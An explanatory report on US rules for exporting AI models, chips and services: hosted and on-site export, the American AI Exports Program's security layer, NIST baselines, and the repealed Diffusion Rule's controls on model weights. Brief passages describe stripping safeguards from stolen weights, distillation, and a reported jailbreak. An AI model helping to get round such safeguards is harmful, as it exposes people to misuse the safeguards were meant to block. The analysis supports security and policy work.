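# Security requirements for exported AI models and systems, and the end-user agreements meant to enforce them

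## What is exported when a country buys a foreign AI system?

AI exports are the chips, models, software and services that companies in one country sell to users in another. Much of this trade comes with security conditions. The seller wants to stop others from copying its models, and its government wants to keep models and computing power away from certain armies, intelligence services and companies. Some conditions are technical, such as encryption and locked server rooms. Others come from export law, or from contracts in which the buyer promises to restrict its own customers too. The United States has the most developed system of this kind.

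A buyer usually gets several products and services together. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies offers hardware, data tools, models, security measures and applications. Every package must comply with export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*. The law firm Steptoe sorts the contents into hardware, software, technology and services. This division is more useful for thinking about security because a chip can be in only one place at a time, software can be copied to many places, and a service ends when the provider stops supplying it.

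In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 different firms, for the programme, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Selection brings government help with marketing but doesn't guarantee a sale. Countries also buy parts of the stack separately. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement covering tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced semiconductors, which will run whatever model their operator loads onto them.

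The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces in full, keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so a spam filter would probably qualify. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes humans at every conceivable task, so the official usage can cause confusion, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out. The exports programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, but agencies need not rewrite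 older regulations and contracts, so both names are still in use.

### Model weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The finished weights are stored in a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

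A model's weights are stored in a fairly small file. At two bytes each, 120 billion weights take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps the defender, because a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how behind them is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief also has an advantage, because stealing one copy of the file is enough.

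Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The owner may not even notice the theft, because the original stays in place. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off, and a thief who returns one drive may have kept a copy on another. The thief can also avoid many safeguards. Commercial AI systems use filters to block harmful requests and answers, but these are separate software that the thief can leave out. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, warns that further training can bypass those safeguards too.

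A thief still needs chips to run the model, and a stolen copy gets none of the developer's later improvements. At the 2026 pace of progress, it falls behind the best models within months, but it never loses the capabilities it had when it was stolen.

### Four forms of export

The exporter's power over a model abroad depends on who holds the weights, the encryption keys, the logs, and the physical site. The keys decrypt the stored model so it can run, and separate keys may protect the customer's own data. The logs record who used the model and often what they asked of it. The site gives physical access to the machines. Contracts vary, but they usually divide control of these four things as follows, from the most exporter control to the least.

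| Form of export | Weights | Encryption keys | Logs | Physical site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access to a model hosted at home | Exporter | Exporter | Exporter | Exporter or its cloud supplier, in the home country |
| Model run by the exporter in the buyer's country | Exporter, on machines abroad | Usually the exporter; the buyer may hold the keys to its own data | Exporter, within limits set by contract and local law | Exporter, landlord or local partner, under the buyer's law |
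| Copy on the buyer's own machines | Buyer | Buyer, unless the exporter retains a key that unlocks the model | Buyer | Buyer |
| Openly published weights | Anyone | None needed | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep any | Anywhere |

When a customer buys access to a model over the internet, it sends requests to a server in the exporter's country and gets answers back, while the weights stay in that country. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this export as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

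In June 2026, the US government showed how much control this leaves with the exporting country. On 12 June it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models of the American company Anthropic, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

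A worldwide off switch gives an exporter worried about misuse nearly all the control it could want, but it would worry a foreign hospital or ministry that had built its work on those models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building AI systems that do not depend on an outside provider, uses the episode as its example of how an organisation can lose a critical capability through someone else's decision.

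Even hosted access lets a buyer copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's answers, which every paying customer receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push a student past the state of the art.

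When the exporter runs the model in the buyer's country, the weights are stored abroad, but the exporter's staff still operate the system. The buyer can keep its data in the country and under its own law, and the exporter can still suspend an account or shut down the whole service. But the guards, power supply and courts are now those of another country, and the host government may be able to compel access to the facility. How well encryption would then protect the weights depends on where the keys are kept and how the hardware responds to tampering. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to include baseline security guardrails in packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power.

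Some buyers want their own copy of the model. According to *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025), companies and public institutions run models on their own machines to keep control of their data, deployment and auditing, and sometimes because it is cheaper under steady use. The paper examines a 30-billion-parameter model on a server with a consumer graphics card, so the foreign site that an exporter worries about could be an ordinary office. When the buyer holds the copy, the exporter can still withhold updates and sue over the contract. It cannot turn the model off unless it has built in a technical lock, and it learns about the model's use mainly from what the buyer chooses to report.

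When a developer publishes a model openly, it does not even keep a record of who has it. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download, under a licence that lets users modify and redistribute them. OpenAI presented the release partly as foreign policy, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes the company's hope that American open weights would "help expand democratic AI rails". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a problem that all countries share, because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release.

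An official American package can also include open weights, because the programme's rules let a US-controlled company supply the model layer by adapting and deploying an open-weight model, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The original weights are already public in that case, so guarding the adapted model's weights protects little beyond the company's own modifications.

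### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a seller needs a licence (the bureau's permission for a transaction) depends on the item, the destination, the end user (who will finally use it) and the end use (what for).

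If a company ships AI servers from California to a buyer in Malaysia, that is an export. If the buyer then sends them to Indonesia, that is a re-export, and American rules still apply even though no American is involved any longer. If the buyer instead sells them to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which the rules can also cover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) shows how export controls combine restrictions based on destination, end user and end use. The destination restriction now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, though companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The end-user restriction already required a licence for any company with its headquarters or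 ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule adds an end-use restriction that requires a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that supply such companies with large amounts of computing power over a network.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as exporting it, even though nothing leaves the country. This is called a "deemed export", and it is how the June order on Anthropic's models could apply to foreign nationals working in American offices.

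That order also raised the question of what is exported when a model is hosted. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the act of running the model and the capability itself. The regulations address sending a file abroad, but they fit a model that answers questions from a server in the United States much less well. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown and published on Mondaq, cites three BIS opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June letter nevertheless treated access to a model as a controlled release. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which the lawyers read as a sign that BIS did not yet have it. They accepted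 that the danger from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities in cyberattacks.

The November rule mostly avoids this problem by attaching the duty to the chips, which are clearly exportable goods, and making the licence depend on whom the data centre serves with them.

### Four failures

People often group at least four different problems together as AI "leaking" abroad, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about the others.

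The first risk is theft of the model's weights. For example, a technician at a data centre abroad could copy a model onto a drive and sell it, leaving all the chips in place. The buyer of the system may have kept all its promises and be as much a victim as the exporter.

A buyer can divert hardware without any AI model being involved. For example, a trading company in Malaysia might order servers for a local data centre, then send them to a customer in China that could not have bought them directly. This is an old kind of smuggling, and it leaves physical traces such as crates, serial numbers, and server rooms that inspectors find empty.

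Counting chips does not reveal whether a forbidden customer is using them remotely. A company with its headquarters in Shanghai rents time on chips in Jakarta and trains its model there over the network, while every chip stays where an inspector expects to find it. BIS wrote the November rule largely for this case, out of concern that rented computing power could produce models for military and intelligence work. Hosted models have the same weakness, since a forbidden customer can open an account through an intermediary. Hoefer mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it.

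Misuse by an authorised customer is the hardest of the four to define. An energy ministry might license a model to look for weaknesses in its own power grid, then use it to look for weaknesses in a neighbouring country's. The user and the machines would still be the ones on the licence, and the requests would be nearly the same as those it allows. The dispute behind the June order shows how small the difference between legitimate use and misuse can be. Officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that might help attackers, but at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research.

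Telling the two apart requires seeing what the customer is doing and judging why. An exporter that hosts the model can at least try, because it has the logs. Once the model runs on the customer's own machines, the customer has the logs instead.

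## What security must a US government-backed export package include?

Companies that want US government backing for an AI export package must include security measures in it and describe them to the Commerce Department. The department has not specified how strong those measures must be. It cites two American cybersecurity standards, accepts foreign equivalents, and weighs security alongside other factors when it chooses packages.

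### The 2025 order

The requirement comes from Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed in July 2025. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order told the department to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that jointly offer one package. Every package must have five layers:

1. computer hardware, data centre storage, cloud services and networking
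2. data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare the data that models use
3. the AI models, and the systems built around them
4. "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems"
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or agriculture

The order doesn't define those security measures further, but two of its other clauses affect security indirectly. A proposal must explain "at a high level" who will build, own and operate the data centres, which largely determines who could access the weights. It must also comply with US export controls, outbound investment rules and "end-user policies", though exporters must obey export controls with or without a government programme.

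The order also directs federal agencies to support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. In return, the government could have demanded more security than the law requires of an ordinary exporter. The administration seemed to intend this in its AI Action Plan, released alongside the order. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the plan's aim of deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

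In October 2025 the department asked the public 28 questions in a Federal Register notice, including how to judge each layer, what conditions consortia should meet, beyond existing law, to get federal support, and how far the programme should promote technical standards abroad. It received 238 comments. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) argued for strict terms, with several layers of physical, network and other controls in line with American standards, governance of the system's use, and independent verification. The Institute for Progress had also wanted baseline guardrails in some packages. The April 2026 call for proposals cites American standards but has no provision for independent verification.

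### What a proposal must contain

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes exports, issued the call as *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). "Pre-set" consortia are standing teams that offer a package to a whole market before they have a buyer. The agency keeps the order's five layers and promises to interpret them "expansively", so the security layer could include a firewall, an encryption system or a service that watches the network for intruders.

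The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page describes this layer as components "supporting the integrity of the AI models, data, and underlying infrastructure". Security engineers use "integrity" to mean protection against tampering, and have a separate term, "confidentiality", for protection against disclosure. On a strict reading, the description leaves out theft of the model weights, though the department probably meant "integrity" more loosely.

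The consortium's lead company, or "anchor member", must describe the privacy and security measures that will protect the software and AI systems. It must also list the "American cybersecurity standards, or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market", that the measures would meet. This information goes into a "concise narrative" that also covers the other layers. The consortium doesn't have to submit a certificate, an audit or test results. If it doesn't have customers yet, it may have to describe its security without knowing whose building will house the servers.

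The offer must include all five layers, but the call allows an individual sale to use only some of them. A foreign ministry could therefore buy only the model and an application from the package, and either hire its own security firm or go without one.

### Who may supply the parts

The department is much more exact about ownership than about security. No company from a "country of concern" may be a consortium member, subcontractor or local partner. The term covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The ban applies to companies with their legal seat or main place of business in such a country, and to companies elsewhere if its government, firms or nationals hold a controlling majority. For example, a maintenance firm in Jakarta that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese shareholder could not service the servers.

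Local partners are worth controlling because a technician with a key to the server room can do more harm than most suppliers. But the department may never learn who they are, because a proposal need not identify subcontractors or local partners outside the consortium unless they are needed to calculate the American share of the hardware. For hardware, data and applications, the proposal must also describe the two largest suppliers by value outside the consortium. The call has no such rule for models or security. However, the largest supplier in every layer must be a consortium member, so the department will know who the largest security supplier is.

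A package may still include some Chinese hardware. A proposal must disclose any product or service in the hardware layer that comes from a company in a country of concern, and this requirement would make little sense if the ban already excluded all such products and services. Presumably a manufacturer that only sells a component to a member doesn't count as a subcontractor, but the call doesn't specify this.

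For the model, the tests apply to the company that owns the intellectual property. US persons or entities must own and control at least 51 percent of that company, and no country of concern may own or control it. This part of the call omits the word "majority", so a minority stake that brings control might disqualify a developer.

An open-weight model can have a foreign owner if a US-controlled company adapts, deploys, secures and supports it. An American firm could probably build a package around an open model from the French company Mistral, but not around one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The call doesn't explain how the department would treat an American model made by further training a Chinese one.

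In exceptional cases the department can waive the American ownership test for a foreign "national champion", which may then supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in its home country. The department cannot waive the ban on members and partners from countries of concern, or the requirement to describe security.

These rules reduce the risk that a supplier secretly works for a rival government. Meeting them shows little about how hard the system is to break into, since an American company with American owners can still leave a model's weights unencrypted.

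### The two American standards

Both standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, and neither is specific to AI.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists security results that an organisation should achieve. Version 2.0, from 2024, sorts them into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Govern" covers who is responsible for security and how much risk the organisation will accept. "Identify" covers knowing what the organisation has, so its inventory should at least include model weights. "Protect" includes keeping data safe in storage, in transit and in use, and model weights are in use whenever the model is running. "Detect", "respond" and "recover" cover noticing an attack, containing it and restoring normal service.

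Organisations choose their own methods under the framework, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. One consortium might encrypt the weights and keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, another might rely mainly on a locked room, and both could describe their measures as aligned with the framework.

NIST Special Publication 800-53B, from 2020, is more specific. It groups "controls" from a large catalogue into three baselines for US federal systems. Controls are individual safeguards, such as keeping a record of visitors. The right baseline depends on how much harm a security failure could do.

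| Baseline | Possible harm from a failure | Number of controls | Added to the baseline below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 149 | – |
| Moderate | Serious | 287 | 138 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 370 | 83 |

The totals include "enhancements", which strengthen a basic control. An agency rates the harm from disclosure, tampering and loss of service separately, and uses the highest rating for the whole system. It can then add controls to the baseline, or remove some and record why.

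### A hospital's server under each baseline

Suppose an American consortium sells a foreign hospital a system that reads scans and drafts patient notes. The hospital wants patient records to stay in the building, so the model runs on a server there, with the weights stored on the server's disks. The baselines would add the following protections, among many others.

| Area | Low | Moderate adds | High adds |
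|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Managed accounts and multi-factor login | Only the access that each job needs; separation of conflicting duties | Monitoring for unusual account use |
| Stored weights | Limits on portable drives; wiping of disks before disposal | Encryption of stored data and backups | A programme to protect equipment from tampering |
| Network | A guarded boundary | Blocking of all traffic that the hospital has not expressly allowed; monitoring of outgoing traffic | Measures to stop encrypted traffic from evading the checks |
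| Server room | Locks and visitor records | Alarms and cameras; checks that departing maintenance equipment holds no data | Separate permission to reach the server itself |
| Logs and testing | Event logs and regular reviews | Automated analysis of logs | Logs on a separate machine; penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in |

Under the low baseline, nothing requires the hospital to encrypt its disks, so a technician who wanted to steal the model might be able to pull one out and read the file at home. Under the moderate baseline, the disk can't be read without the key, and it is harder to send the file out over the network. An administrator who maintains the model might still be able to open the file and copy it. The high baseline makes that theft harder to hide because the logs are on another machine, and a penetration test may have exposed the weakness beforehand.

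Even the high baseline might not protect the weights, because each organisation chooses which information the encryption control covers. The hospital could list its patient records and leave out the model.

The choice of baseline may also depend little on the model's value. A hospital system that helps treat patients might rate high because its failure could kill someone. If the hospital used the same model on another server only to answer questions about visiting hours, that server might rate low, although a thief would gain as much from copying its disks. NIST's method allows for harm to other organisations and to the country, so an assessor could count the developer's loss and the danger from a stolen model. But the call for proposals doesn't assign this assessment to the hospital, the consortium or the department.

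NIST's catalogue includes some of the controls that would help most against theft of the weights, but none of its three baselines includes them. One aims to prevent data from leaving through the network boundary. Another requires two people to approve a sensitive action, and a third involves checking at the exit for data or components being carried out. A consortium that adopted the full high baseline would still have to add all three by tailoring.

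Hospital staff would also have to carry out many of these controls. The consortium can configure encryption before delivery, but it needs the hospital's agreement to review visitor records on site.

### How the department decides

The Commerce Department makes the decision in consultation with the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. It considers four factors:

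- whether the proposal complies with the programme's requirements
- how far it could advance the goals of the 2025 order
- its "national security posture", including export controls, end users, end uses and cybersecurity
- its "cybersecurity architecture and standards alignment"

For the last of these, the department considers whether the proposal "advances outcomes consistent with American standards". The call gives the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53B as examples, and also accepts "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard for managing information security, would presumably qualify. A consortium that chooses SP 800-53B doesn't have to meet any particular baseline, and one that chooses the Cybersecurity Framework might not commit to any specific control.

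The department uses no fixed scoring formula. No single factor is necessarily decisive, and the weight of each can change with the proposal and the market. CyberScoop read the call as giving officials wide latitude. Still, the Department of Commerce's *FAQs* lists cybersecurity architecture and standards alignment among the concerns that can lead to rejection. A rejected consortium may revise its proposal and try again.

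Some of this flexibility is reasonable. A hospital in Germany or Japan already has local security rules to follow, and adding American ones could create paperwork without making anything safer. The packages also differ too much for one list of controls, since a chatbot that runs in the United States doesn't need the same protection as a data centre abroad. The programme is meant to win customers who might otherwise buy Chinese technology, so expensive requirements could work against that goal.

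The department could still have set a minimum by requiring the moderate baseline, or its equivalent, wherever a package places unpublished weights on a buyer's premises. It set numerical thresholds elsewhere. For example, it presumes that hardware meets the American content test if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States, and it uses the same percentage for model ownership.

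The call has no rule on protecting model weights. It mentions weights only in the term "open-weight". Its closing legal terms cover export controls, antitrust law, confidentiality and the costs of applying. Those terms require every resulting transaction to comply with export law, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed its specific control on model weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

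### The first 33 packages

Consortia submitted 78 applications in the first round, which closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department designated 33 consortia on 16 November. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes them as the first group, so some of the other applications may still succeed. Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks each lead at least one consortium, the Free Press Journal reported.

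Some of these offers have little in common with the hospital example. Salesforce's package, according to Stan, runs on the company's own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, with AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other companies. A foreign customer would reach it over the network and would probably never hold the weights. The same duty to describe security applies to this package as to one that puts a model in a hospital basement.

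Designation puts a package on a menu that American officials present to foreign buyers. It can also bring introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, but it doesn't guarantee a licence or a loan.

Designation doesn't certify a package's security, even though the International Trade Administration describes the menu as "vetted". The call doesn't provide for anyone to inspect the finished installation, so a foreign buyer would have to make its own checks. If the department learns that a proposal's hardware is less than 51 percent American, it may ask the consortium for changes, but the call has no matching provision for security that falls short of its description.

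Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply as an "on-demand" consortium, which seeks federal backing for a single deal. According to the Department of Commerce, such a consortium needs to supply only the layers that the deal requires. The April call left the rules for these consortia to later notices or guidance. Unless those rules require a security layer, a consortium could win backing to sell chips and a model with no security measures in the package.

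## Does export law require AI model weights to be protected?

No US export rule now in force requires a company to protect a model's weights. One rule would have required it and was in the regulations for 22 months, but the government never enforced it. The remaining rules cover who receives a model and what they use it for, so a company can follow all of them while keeping the weights on an unencrypted disk.

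### The weights control of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Most of the rule limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also added model weights to the US control list, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the control on model weights partly on the grounds that a thief could easily copy the weights and remove the model's safeguards. BIS also reasoned that a rival with a model's code but not its weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model, and BIS was already controlling those chips.

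The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The rule gives a simple example of how to count them. In a one-layer network with N weights, each training example takes 2N operations to produce an answer and 4N to work backwards through the network and correct it. Training on D examples therefore takes

6 × N × D operations.

By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words), since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is roughly 10²⁶. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability because, for a given design, more computing power generally produces a better model. It accepted that someone might find a better measure.

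A developer couldn't easily use distillation to get under the threshold. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model to the new model's total. A small "student" of a controlled model would therefore usually have been controlled too.

BIS exempted published weights, however much computing power had gone into them. It also exempted modified versions of published models, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what it would take to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) Closed models were exempt if they were trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published one, BIS reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The control would therefore have covered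 fewer closed models whenever somebody published a stronger model.

Oddly, this meant a developer needed a licence to send its weights privately to a bank in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the bank, could download them. BIS defended this by saying that open models were then weaker than the best closed ones, that it knew of none trained above the threshold, and that small companies and safety researchers benefited from them.

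The rule also covered models trained by non-Americans. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a large closed model on advanced chips subject to US export rules, the model's weights became subject to those rules too, wherever the company sent them. Further training on other hardware didn't change that.

### Where the weights could go

Exporters needed a licence to send weights anywhere in the world, except to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Those companies could store the weights in almost any country outside Macau and Country Group D:5, but only in a facility that met three sets of security duties. BIS would normally refuse applications for anyone else, so a Brazilian company would probably have failed to get permission to keep a controlled model even in Germany.

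Under the rule, a company from one of the favoured places didn't need a licence to let its permanent employees work with the weights, whatever their nationality. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had no such exemption.

### Validated data centres

In 2024, BIS opened its "validated end-user" scheme to data centres, so that an operator that passed a security review could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule later divided the scheme into two kinds of approval.

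Universal approval let companies from the favoured places build in most of the world. They could put no more than a quarter of their computing power outside those places, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. National approval was open to companies from most of the world but covered only one country. BIS capped the computing power it allowed at a level about a year behind what the most advanced models would need.

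The security guidelines for both kinds are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text in an archive of AI laws. Three of the guidelines also applied to any other facility that stored controlled weights under the licence exception. They were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule, and among other things they required an operator to:

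- meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for commercial cloud services that handle unclassified data, along with nine further NIST controls, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year
- build the server area without windows, and either keep guards on patrol at all hours or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- store the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and log how people used the models
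- vet everyone with unescorted access, turn away anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a D:5 country or Macau, and run a programme to detect insider threats

The operator also had to limit how fast each connection to the weights could send data, capping it at the rate needed for the connection's intended use. If somebody could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the operator had to replace the connection with a narrow interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

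This was a demanding test. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of one megabit per second, far slower than ordinary home broadband, could send all of it out in about six months.

These guidelines were far more specific than anything in the 2026 call for export packages. They required operators to rate the weights as high-impact information, so a server needed strong protection even if its model was used only for a low-stakes task, such as answering questions about visiting hours. But the duties came only with exports and validated status, so a developer that kept its weights on American servers and never sought that status had none of these duties.

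### Objections and repeal

The loudest complaints were about chips. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits on chip exports would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission wanted all EU countries to be able to buy chips without limits, but the list of favoured countries included France and Germany and left out Poland and Portugal.

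BIS adopted much of this criticism when it changed course under President Trump. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau cited the burden on industry, the damage to relations with "second-tier" countries and the harm to American innovation. These are weak arguments against guarding weights. Foreign customers could still have used the most advanced American models over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on such access. BIS dropped the weights control along with the unpopular chip rule that contained it.

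The repeal took a year and a half. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. But an announcement alone can't repeal a regulation. *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, shows the exception for favoured countries still in place in August 2026.

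Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into the announcement. The Commerce Department told the GAO that it had only "initiated" a rescission, and the GAO accepted this and found no final repeal to review. But, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, the GAO also decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS hadn't submitted that instruction.

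The Commerce Department drafted a replacement and withdrew it in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft dealt with chips and would have required on-site inspections for larger purchases and investment in the United States for the largest.

BIS finally removed the Diffusion Rule through its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule controls chips and the data centres that use them, but not model weights themselves.

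### What still applies to a model sent abroad

Unpublished weights are still subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and sending them to another country is an export, but they no longer have their own entry on the control list. The weights of a general-purpose model would presumably fall into EAR99, the leftover category for ordinary commercial items, which companies can send to most countries without a licence. The weights of a specialised model could be treated differently. For example, if a developer trained a model on controlled missile designs, its weights could count as controlled missile technology.

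Even EAR99 items require a licence for some uses, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, certain missiles, and work for military intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries. The rule on ordinary military users in China has been narrower, because it applies only to a set list of items that probably wouldn't cover an EAR99 model. In May 2025, BIS also issued guidance on training AI models for military use on behalf of companies based in D:5 countries, and warned of civil and criminal penalties for acting without permission, according to Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*.

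Exporters must also check BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that generally can't receive even EAR99 items without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended the restriction to companies at least half owned by listed ones, since a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that change on hold six weeks later. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has renewed it, exporters must now also find out who owns their customers.

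Exporters need permission to send almost anything to Cuba, Iran or North Korea, which are under broad embargoes, but China is under only an arms embargo. On a plain reading, an American company could now send the weights of a closed frontier model to an ordinary software firm in Shanghai without a licence, provided the firm wasn't listed and the exporter didn't know of a forbidden use. If BIS heard about the sale beforehand, it could stop it by writing to the company to impose a licence requirement, as it did with Anthropic in June.

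The regulations don't cover published software and technology, so a company can post open weights without checking who downloads them. Software or technology counts as published only if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, so a release to approved researchers who promise not to share the weights wouldn't qualify.

Software that encrypts data has its own entries on the control list, with wide exceptions for commercial products. These entries might apply to the program that protects or runs a model, but hardly to the weights, which don't encrypt anything. Under the regulations, sending or storing an unclassified file abroad is also not an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient, nobody else gets the key, and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a D:5 country.

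A developer could use this provision to keep a backup of its weights in a foreign data centre. It would be less useful for running the model there, because the computer has to decrypt the weights first. Handing over the decryption key would also count as releasing the weights themselves.

### Is online access an export?

BIS's older opinions on cloud software suggest that export law does not require AI model weights to be protected. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes similar advice on rented computing power: the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

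The Diffusion Rule worked on the same principle. BIS wanted to control where model weights were located so that it could leave foreign customers free to use the models. Validated data centres could also sell access to models, and BIS said it would forbid this only if it also put equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

The standing regulations contain no general licence requirement for using a hosted model. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models briefly departed from that approach, and the November rule's limits on rented computing power are a narrower departure. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that BIS has clear authority from Congress for all of this.

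Other rules still limit whom a provider can serve. Americans may not support weapons programmes or certain military intelligence services, even when no item crosses a border, and Treasury sanctions cover services as well as goods. An American company that knowingly let a sanctioned Iranian firm use its chatbot could break the law without exporting anything.

### A server in the Netherlands

Suppose an American developer copies an unpublished frontier model to a server in the Netherlands, where its Dutch subsidiary will run it for European customers. The transfer is an export even though the model stays within one corporate group. But the weights are probably EAR99, the Netherlands is not under embargo, the subsidiary isn't on a restricted-party list, and the planned use is commercial. The developer therefore needs no licence unless BIS has sent it a letter requiring one.

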